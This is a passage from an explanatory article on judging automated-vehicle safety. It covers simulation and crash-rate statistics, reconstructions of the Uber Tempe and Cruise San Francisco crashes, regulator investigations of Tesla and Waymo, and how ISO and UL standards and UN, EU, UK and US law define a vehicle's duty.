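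Simulation can't establish how often a real sensor fails, because it reproduces only the effects its designers included. According to Berk and colleagues, that would require knowing in advance which effects matter and proving that the simulation reproduces them. In 2018 they knew of no comprehensive simulation method that met both requirements for perception. The NIST researchers report that CARLA's images do not look like photographs, that its weather is simplified, and that its cameras show no motion blur at high speed. Their two drives with a real car showed similar kinds of failure but did not confirm the distances or confidence values from the simulation.

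Measurements on a test track can provide some of the missing numbers. Suppose a sensor misses 0.1% of objects in dry weather and 2% in rain, and it rains for 10% of driving time. The average miss rate is then 0.9 × 0.1% + 0.1 × 2% = 0.29%. Berk and colleagues describe a method of this kind, which needs less driving than an ordinary road test. However, it includes only factors that engineers already know and can measure, and it can cover only some of their interactions.

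### Counting crashes instead

Another view is that a car should be judged by how many people it injures, regardless of its specification. Berk and colleagues quote the German government's ethics commission on automated driving, which held that approving automated systems is justifiable only if they promise at least to reduce harm compared with human drivers. A crash record measures harm directly. It includes failures that nobody thought to specify and gives no weight to perception errors without consequences.

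Crash records also show overall safety fairly well once a fleet has driven far enough. Suppose human drivers have one injury crash per million kilometres on the same roads, and a fleet has 20 in 100 million kilometres instead of the expected 100. The best estimate is 80% fewer injury crashes, with a 95% range of 69% to 88%. Deaths are much rarer, and if human drivers had one fatal crash per 100 million kilometres, the fleet would need to drive 300 million kilometres without one to show that it was safer.

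The result depends on the accuracy of the benchmark. If the fleet avoids motorways and bad weather, the benchmark should use human crashes from the same streets and conditions. People also leave many minor crashes unreported, while a company with sensors on every car may record them all. If the right benchmark in the example were 50 crashes instead of 100, the reduction would be 60%. The emergency-braking example in ISO 21448 allows for such uncertainty by using the highest plausible distance driven and the lowest plausible number of human crashes, which makes the target stricter. A benchmark can also leave out part of the driving task, as Waymo's estimate for the Santa Monica collision left out the choice of speed.

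An average over 100 million kilometres can also hide serious problems in rare conditions. If the fleet drove 0.1% of that distance (100,000 km) in dense fog, the expected number of injury crashes there would be only one, with a 37% chance of none, even if the fleet were ten times as dangerous as an average human driver in those conditions.

Software updates cause a similar difficulty because even a small change can alter a system's behaviour considerably. If the latest version has driven two million kilometres without an injury crash, a version exactly as dangerous as a human driver would have had a 14% chance of doing the same. Adding the kilometres driven by earlier versions is justified only if there is evidence that the update did not make the car less safe.

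Crash counts do not reveal causes either. Two fleets could have the same number of crashes, one because its perception misses pedestrians and the other because its planner drives too fast past parked vans.

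## What do crash investigations, standards and laws demand?

A crash investigation can reveal causes that statistics leave out. Investigators reconstruct the true state of the road and can compare it with the perceived state that the car recorded. For two crashes, the public record is detailed enough to do this almost second by second.

### Tempe, 2018

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car run by Uber's Advanced Technologies Group killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. The road was dry and lit, and the car's sensors reported no faults. She walked from the median towards the right-hand lane, where the car was travelling at about 44 mph (71 km/h). NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) lists what the car recorded:

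| Time before impact | True state | Perceived class | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 s | Woman near the median, 107 m ahead | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 s | Walking across | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 s | Walking across | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 s | Walking across | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 s | Walking across | Alternates between vehicle and unknown | Alternates between the two |
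| 2.6 s | Walking across | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 s | Walking across | Bicycle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 1.5 s | Entering the car's lane | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's way |
| 1.2 s | In the car's lane | Bicycle | In the car's way |

Whenever the software changed an object's class, it discarded the object's earlier positions and so could not tell which way the object was moving. It instead relied on the usual behavior of each class, assuming that a vehicle or bicycle would follow its lane and an unknown object would stay still. Each time it reclassified the woman crossing the road, it therefore treated her as a new object that did not seem to be heading for the car's lane.

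Uber's test car was supposed to change its plan if an object's predicted path crossed its own. Until 1.5 s before impact, no predicted path did. Those predictions were wrong, so the car drove on without breaking the rule. Under Uber's braking limits, it needed about 42 m to stop, and at its speed it covered that distance in 2.1 s. It therefore had to start braking at least 2.1 s before impact, but it did not predict that the pedestrian would be fully in its path until 1.2 s before impact.

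By then the perceived state was nearly right, but the braking rule failed. If avoiding a collision required braking harder or more abruptly than the limits allowed, the software suppressed braking for one second while it checked the hazard or the human operator took over. Uber had added this delay because it feared that false alarms would cause violent manoeuvres. After that second, the software would brake hard only if doing so could prevent the collision entirely. It could not, so the car sounded an alert and began to slow gently. Tempe police determined that the car could brake at 0.92 g on that road. A rough calculation from the recorded speeds suggests that braking this hard after a delay of 0.3 s would have reduced the impact speed from 39 mph to about 20 mph.

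The design also made no provision for people crossing outside a crosswalk, although operators told investigators that they routinely encountered such people. The NTSB found that the probable cause was the operator's failure to watch the road because she was distracted by her phone, and it listed Uber's inadequate risk assessment among the contributing factors. Uber later changed the software to keep an object's history when its class changed, to allow for pedestrians crossing anywhere, and to brake without the delay. In Uber's simulation of the crash, the new software detected the pedestrian 4.5 s before impact and stopped the car in time. The simulation is weak evidence that the software would prevent other crashes, because the engineers had just studied this one.

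### San Francisco, 2023

On 2 October 2023, a Nissan with a human driver hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her in front of a driverless car operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car hit her, stopped, and then dragged her about 20 feet (6 m) while trying to pull over. Cruise commissioned a review from the law firm Quinn Emanuel, which includes a technical analysis by the engineering consultancy Exponent. Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, merges the timelines from both. Times in this table count from the moment the Cruise car hit her:

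| Time | True state | Perceived state | What the car did |
|---|---|---|---|
| −7.9 to −5.3 s | Pedestrian crosses the car's lane | Pedestrian who will be out of the way in time | Accelerated to 13.5 mph |
| −2.9 s | Nissan hits her in the next lane | Pedestrian and Nissan, both tracked | Held 17.6 mph |
| −0.78 s | She lands in the car's lane, 6.6 m ahead | Pedestrian, tracked only intermittently | Sped up slightly |
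| 0 s | The front bumper hits her | Collision with the side of the car | Had just begun to brake |
| 1.8 s | She is under the car, which is in the outermost lane | Side collision, car not yet in the outermost lane | Stopped, then began to pull over |
| 5.8 s | She is still under the car | Wheel speeds that do not match | Began to stop |

After a collision, the car's response depended on what it had hit, where the impact was and how severe it seemed. According to Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023), in many cases the car would pull over out of traffic, and in others it would stay where it was. In this crash, pulling over was the correct response to the inputs the car had, but two of them were false. The software wrongly concluded that the pedestrian had hit the side of the car, which called for pulling over. Exponent found that an inaccurate record of her position contributed to this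 mistake. The car was also already in the outermost lane, where it could have stayed, but its map mislabelled the edge of that lane.

The software treated every object that was not a large vehicle as a vulnerable person, so the car could apply the right rule from her position alone, without recognising her as a pedestrian. When she was near the bumper, the car's body blocked much of the lidar's view of her. A side camera showed her feet and lower legs throughout, but the software never classified or tracked them after the impact.

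Memory could have helped here, because the car had tracked the pedestrian for most of the 38 s before it hit her, and a person who has just been struck a few feet away cannot have disappeared. Koopman argues that the car should have needed a remote operator's approval before moving again. Instead it set off about a twentieth of a second after stopping, and the operators connected while it was pulling over. In terms of Moses's principle, "nobody is under the car" is a necessary condition for moving, and the car did not know that this was true.

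Cruise estimated that a similar collision with a risk of serious injury would happen once every 10 to 100 million miles. According to Quinn Emanuel, the fleet had driven a little over five million miles. At those rates, the chance of at least one such collision over that distance is between 5% and 39%, so the company could easily have driven that far without discovering the fault. Cruise recalled the software on 950 vehicles and reported that the updated software would have kept the car still.

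### Tesla and reduced visibility

The US regulator, NHTSA, is investigating whether Tesla's cars can detect when they cannot see. It opened the investigation in October 2024 after four crashes in reduced visibility involving Full Self-Driving, a driver-assistance system that a person must supervise. It upgraded the case to an engineering analysis on 18 March 2026, according to its *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026). Electrek's *Tesla is one step away from having to recall FSD* reports that the investigation covers about 3.2 million vehicles. FOX 13 Seattle's *NHTSA heightens investigation into Tesla's driver-assistance system*, citing Reuters, reports nine incidents that could be linked to the problem, one of them fatal, and six more under review.

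Tesla's software includes a monitor that is supposed to detect when the cameras see poorly and warn the driver. If the monitor wrongly reports good visibility, the software can give no warning and still satisfy the rule "warn the driver if visibility is degraded". NHTSA (2026) is examining whether the monitor detects poor visibility and leaves the driver enough time to respond. In the crashes under review, the system also lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it, according to Jalopnik's *NHTSA Steps Up Investigation Into Tesla FSD In Low Visibility Conditions*.

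NHTSA was still collecting evidence on 2 July 2026, when it sent Tesla *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026). On the same day it closed an older investigation into unexpected slowing, which covered 695,000 Teslas. Reuters' *U.S. closes 2022 probe into 695,000 Tesla vehicles over unexpected braking* (2026) attributes the closure to a low demonstrated hazard. The two decisions fit the earlier distinction between missed objects and needless stops.

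### Waymo and school buses

In October 2025, NHTSA opened an investigation after a Waymo robotaxi in Atlanta stopped for a school bus, then drove round it while children were getting off. Waymo said the car had approached from an angle where the bus's flashing lights and stop sign were not visible. The school district in Austin, Texas, then reported that its bus cameras had recorded a series of Waymo cars passing buses illegally. Waymo recalled the software on about 3,000 vehicles in December 2025. The district had reported further violations after the software update, and NTSB opened its own investigation in January 2026.

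If the lights really were out of view in Atlanta, the uncertainty set included both a bus with its lights flashing and one with them off. Waiting is lawful in both cases, although it takes longer. A rule that lets the car proceed unless it sees flashing lights is too weak when the car's angle hides them, however good the camera is.

### Was it perception or the rule?

One way to separate the two is to replace the perceived state with the true state and ask whether the car's rules would then have produced a safe action:

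| Moment | Would correct inputs have been enough? |
|---|---|
| Tempe, more than about 2 s before impact | Yes, if the car had also predicted that she would keep walking |
| Tempe, the last 1.2 s | No, because the rule suppressed braking |
| San Francisco, before the Cruise car hit her | Not until she was in its lane, because the planner ignored the danger from the Nissan |
| San Francisco, after the impact | Yes, the car would have stayed still |
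| Tesla, vehicle ahead not detected | Probably |
| Waymo in Atlanta | Probably, but no camera on the car could have supplied them if the lights were out of view |

The test identifies what went wrong but not what to repair. The Cruise car failed because of a wrong position and a wrong map, yet a rule against moving after any collision with a person would have prevented the failure despite both errors. Such a rule would reduce availability, since some cars would block traffic after minor contact.

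Several of these failures began with a requirement that nobody had written down. *Mind the Gaps* (Burton, Habli and colleagues, 2020) defines the *semantic gap* as the difference between what people intend a system to do and what its specification states. The paper attributes this gap to the complexity of the surroundings, the complexity of the system, and the transfer of decisions from people to machines. Human drivers know without being told that pedestrians sometimes cross in the middle of a block, but Uber's software needed this to be specified. Testing the software only against its specification would not have revealed the omission.

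### What the standards ask for

ISO 26262, the standard for electronic systems in cars, deals with malfunctions, so it is little help in cases like these, where investigators found no broken sensor. ISO 21448 (2022) covers hazards that arise when nothing has failed but a function is badly specified or does not perform well enough.

In the process that Betschinske and colleagues outline, developers first describe the intended function. They identify behaviour that could cause harm, such as braking for no reason, and set an acceptance criterion for the remaining risk. They then search for weaknesses in the specification or the system, and for the *triggering conditions* that expose them. In Tempe, a weakness was the discarded history and a triggering condition was a person pushing a bicycle across the road. Developers must test the dangerous scenarios they know about and show that the risk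 from unknown ones is acceptably low. For the unknown scenarios, the standard recommends exploratory driving and long-term fleet tests. Monitoring continues after release.

ISO 21448 offers several principles for choosing an acceptable level of risk but does not set a number. For example, a new system should be no more dangerous than a comparable existing one, or it should prevent more harm than it causes. An annex works through the example of automatic emergency braking, using the average distance that people drive between rear-end collisions as a benchmark. If the cars in a country cover 600 billion km a year and have 200,000 such collisions, the benchmark is one collision per 3 million km. Developers can then add a safety factor. A different benchmark would give a different target, so two companies can both follow the standard and accept different risks.

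The other standards also leave the number to the developer:

| Standard | How it deals with the gap | Main evidence | Required failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 21448 | Searches for weaknesses and the conditions that expose them | Scenario tests, road tests, monitoring after release | None; gives worked examples |
| ISO/TS 5083 (2025) | Covers the design and testing of the whole automated driving system | A safety case with supporting tests | None |
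| ISO/PAS 8800 (2024) | Adds requirements for data, training and monitoring of AI components | Records and tests from the whole AI life cycle | None |
| UL 4600 (first published 2020) | Requires an argument that covers perception, its limits and unknown hazards | A safety case, independent assessment and measurements from the road | None |

A draft of ISO/TS 5083, which Betschinske and colleagues quote, suggested that a system with no supervising driver, but with a person ready to take over, needs about as much real-world test driving as current assistance systems. They point out that calculating the distance in the usual way would make tests of more automated systems unfeasibly long. The draft's suggestion is practical, but a shorter test does not provide evidence that a system meets a stricter target. The rest of the evidence would have to come from simulation, component tests or analysis,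 each of which has weaknesses.

UL 4600, an American standard, addresses assumptions most directly. It requires developers to define *safety performance indicators*, measurements that show whether the claims in the safety case still hold on the road. For example, if the safety case claims that perception never loses a pedestrian within 15 m for longer than half a second, an indicator could count the pedestrians who disappear from the object list at close range. The Cruise car would have triggered this indicator. But an indicator computed from the car's own data can miss the same people that perception misses, and the standard does not set a limit on the number of violations.

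### How much of the problem is AI?

ISO/PAS 8800 assumes that developers have already analysed the whole vehicle and written requirements for it. In *What's Really Different with AI?*, Nolte, Salem and colleagues (2025) criticise the standard for requiring developers to trace those requirements to the AI components without giving a method for doing so. They also argue that engineers blame machine learning for difficulties that any automated vehicle would have. For example, nobody can foresee everything that happens on an open road, whether the vehicle interprets the road with a neural network or hand-written code.

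One proposal is to specify safe behaviour first, without reference to the technology. In its example, a pedestrian is hidden between parked vehicles, and the hazard is that the vehicle follows the lane too fast to slow down in time. The underlying weakness is that the specification never mentions hidden areas. Engineers turn to the AI only after establishing this, and they then require the training data to contain labelled hidden areas. An engineer who started from the AI instead could raise a detector's score on visible pedestrians for years without finding the problem.

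The Tempe crash supports this view. Discarding the history, ignoring people outside crosswalks and suppressing the brakes were all design decisions, and a better-trained network would not have reversed them. Nolte and colleagues accept that AI brings its own risks. Small changes in the input can greatly change the output, and engineers cannot inspect a network with up to trillions of parameters as they would a conventional design. They call their approach a starting point, and their hypothetical case study shows where requirements could come from but not that cars built to meet them would be safer.

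### What the law requires

Legal rules differ in how precisely they describe the duty, and in which version of the road they refer to:

| Rule | Test | What it refers to |
|---|---|---|
| UN Regulation 157 (automated lane keeping) | Cause no collision that is "reasonably foreseeable and preventable" | The true state, limited to what was foreseeable and, in some tests, visible |
| EU Regulation 2022/1426 (fully automated vehicles) | Handle foreseeable critical situations, with acceptable remaining risk | Foreseeable hazards, and actual harm |
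| UK Automated Vehicles Act 2024 | At least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers" | What a good driver would have noticed, and actual harm |
| US federal defect law | No unreasonable risk to safety | Actual risk, whatever the car perceived |

None of these rules defines the vehicle's duty by what the vehicle perceives. If one did, a manufacturer could reduce its obligations by fitting worse sensors.

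**United Nations.** Regulation 157, in force since 2021, turns "preventable" into conditions that a laboratory can test. When another vehicle cuts in, the automated car must avoid a collision if the time left before impact is more than

$$\frac{v_{\text{rel}}}{2 \times 6\ \text{m/s}^2} + 0.35\ \text{s}$$

where $v_{\text{rel}}$ is the difference in speed. At a difference of 10 m/s, this is about 1.2 s, or a gap of 12 m. The duty applies only if the other vehicle's sideways movement has been visible for at least 0.72 s. That wording makes the duty depend on what a car could have seen, and leaves the manufacturer responsible if its sensors failed to see it.

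A broader UN regulation covers automated driving systems in general. A working party approved the draft in January 2026 and sent it to the UN's forum for vehicle regulations for a vote that June. It requires manufacturers to have a safety management system, make a safety case, test their systems and monitor them in service. The systems must perform at least as well as a competent and careful human driver.

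**European Union.** The 2022 regulation is unusual in suggesting a numerical criterion. Its indicative figure is 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour of operation, which manufacturers may consider alongside accident data and the state of the art. Confirming this rate directly would take the 30 million hours calculated earlier, with no deaths. The EU's AI Act leaves most requirements for vehicles to type-approval rules like this regulation. A separate product liability directive covers software and applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. It treats a product as defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect, so an injured person does not have to show that the manufacturer was careless.

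**United Kingdom.** The 2024 Act allows the government to authorise a vehicle only if it can drive itself "safely and legally", meaning to an acceptably safe standard and with an acceptably low risk of committing a traffic offence. To guide these judgements, the government must publish a statement of safety principles that aims for both the "careful and competent" standard and roads that are safer overall than they would be without automated vehicles. A fleet could make the roads safer on average and still miss the first aim by doing things that no careful driver would do. The government began collecting evidence for the statement in 2025 and planned to have the Act fully in operation in the second half of 2027.

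In the United States, manufacturers certify their own vehicles to federal safety standards, and the states regulate how vehicles operate on the road. In 2019, NTSB noted that the federal regulator, NHTSA, had no required standard for automated driving systems and had proposed no test of minimum performance. Certification still covers the vehicle's equipment. On 3 September 2026, Tesla began commercial service in Austin with its Cybercab, which has no steering wheel or pedals, and NHTSA opened an inquiry the same day. In *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026), NHTSA asks what process and data Tesla relied on, and how far the certification depended on treating some standards as inapplicable.

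The federal government controls how a car drives mainly by investigating defects and seeking recalls, mostly after something has gone wrong. State traffic laws cover part of what federal rules do not. Arizona requires drivers to exercise due care to avoid hitting any pedestrian on any roadway, including one crossing unlawfully. California requires drivers approaching someone in a crosswalk to take due care and slow down or do whatever else is necessary for that person's safety. In Koopman's view, the Cruise car's acceleration towards the pedestrian while she was still in its lane was inconsistent with California's rule.

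### Judging by the outcome or by what was foreseeable

Whether the Cruise car should have avoided hitting the pedestrian depends on whether it is judged against a human driver or against what its own hardware could do. Exponent estimated that a driver needs 1.1 to 1.6 s to respond to an expected hazard, and the pedestrian was in the car's lane for only 0.78 s before the impact, so a reasonable human driver would probably have hit her too. But Exponent also found that the car could have avoided her completely if it had commanded the brakes as soon as she landed in its lane, half a second earlier than it did. The dragging fails both tests, because an attentive driver would have known that there had been an impact and would not have driven on without checking.

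Those who favour a duty based on outcomes can point out that the manufacturer, not the people its car injures, chooses the sensors, the software and the streets. Those people also rarely have access to the data that would show what the car should have perceived. If the manufacturer pays for every collision its car causes, it has a reason to fix failures that no regulator has thought of. It also cannot defend itself by showing that the car obeyed its rules, as Uber's car did for most of the approach in Tempe.

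However, a required outcome gives engineers poor guidance. No software could obey a rule never to hit anyone and still get anywhere, as the examples of the parked van and the pedestrian crossing showed. Serious crashes are also too rare to show quickly whether a new version complies. A duty tied to foreseeable and perceivable hazards avoids these problems because engineers can test it in advance, as with the 0.72 s in the UN regulation. It is also fairer when someone does something nobody could have anticipated.

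Its weakness is that someone has to decide what counts as foreseeable and perceivable. This was fairly clear in Tempe. The NTSB describes a test at the same spot, under the same lighting, in which a police officer could see a person with a bicycle from 637 feet (194 m). The officer was driving at 5 mph and knew what to look for, so an ordinary driver might have needed to be closer, but the car had a clear line of sight throughout. Human eyesight is a less suitable limit where a car's sensors are better. For example, if lidar correctly detected someone in the dark whom no driver would see, a duty limited to what people can perceive would excuse the car for failing to act on that detection.

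The two kinds of duty can apply to different decisions. Liability for the outcome determines who pays, and it does not require a list of scenarios. Permission to drive has to depend on what engineers can demonstrate beforehand, which means foreseeable hazards, stated assumptions about perception and a limit on the remaining risk. A car could therefore meet every condition of its approval and injure someone it was not required to anticipate, and its manufacturer would still have to pay.
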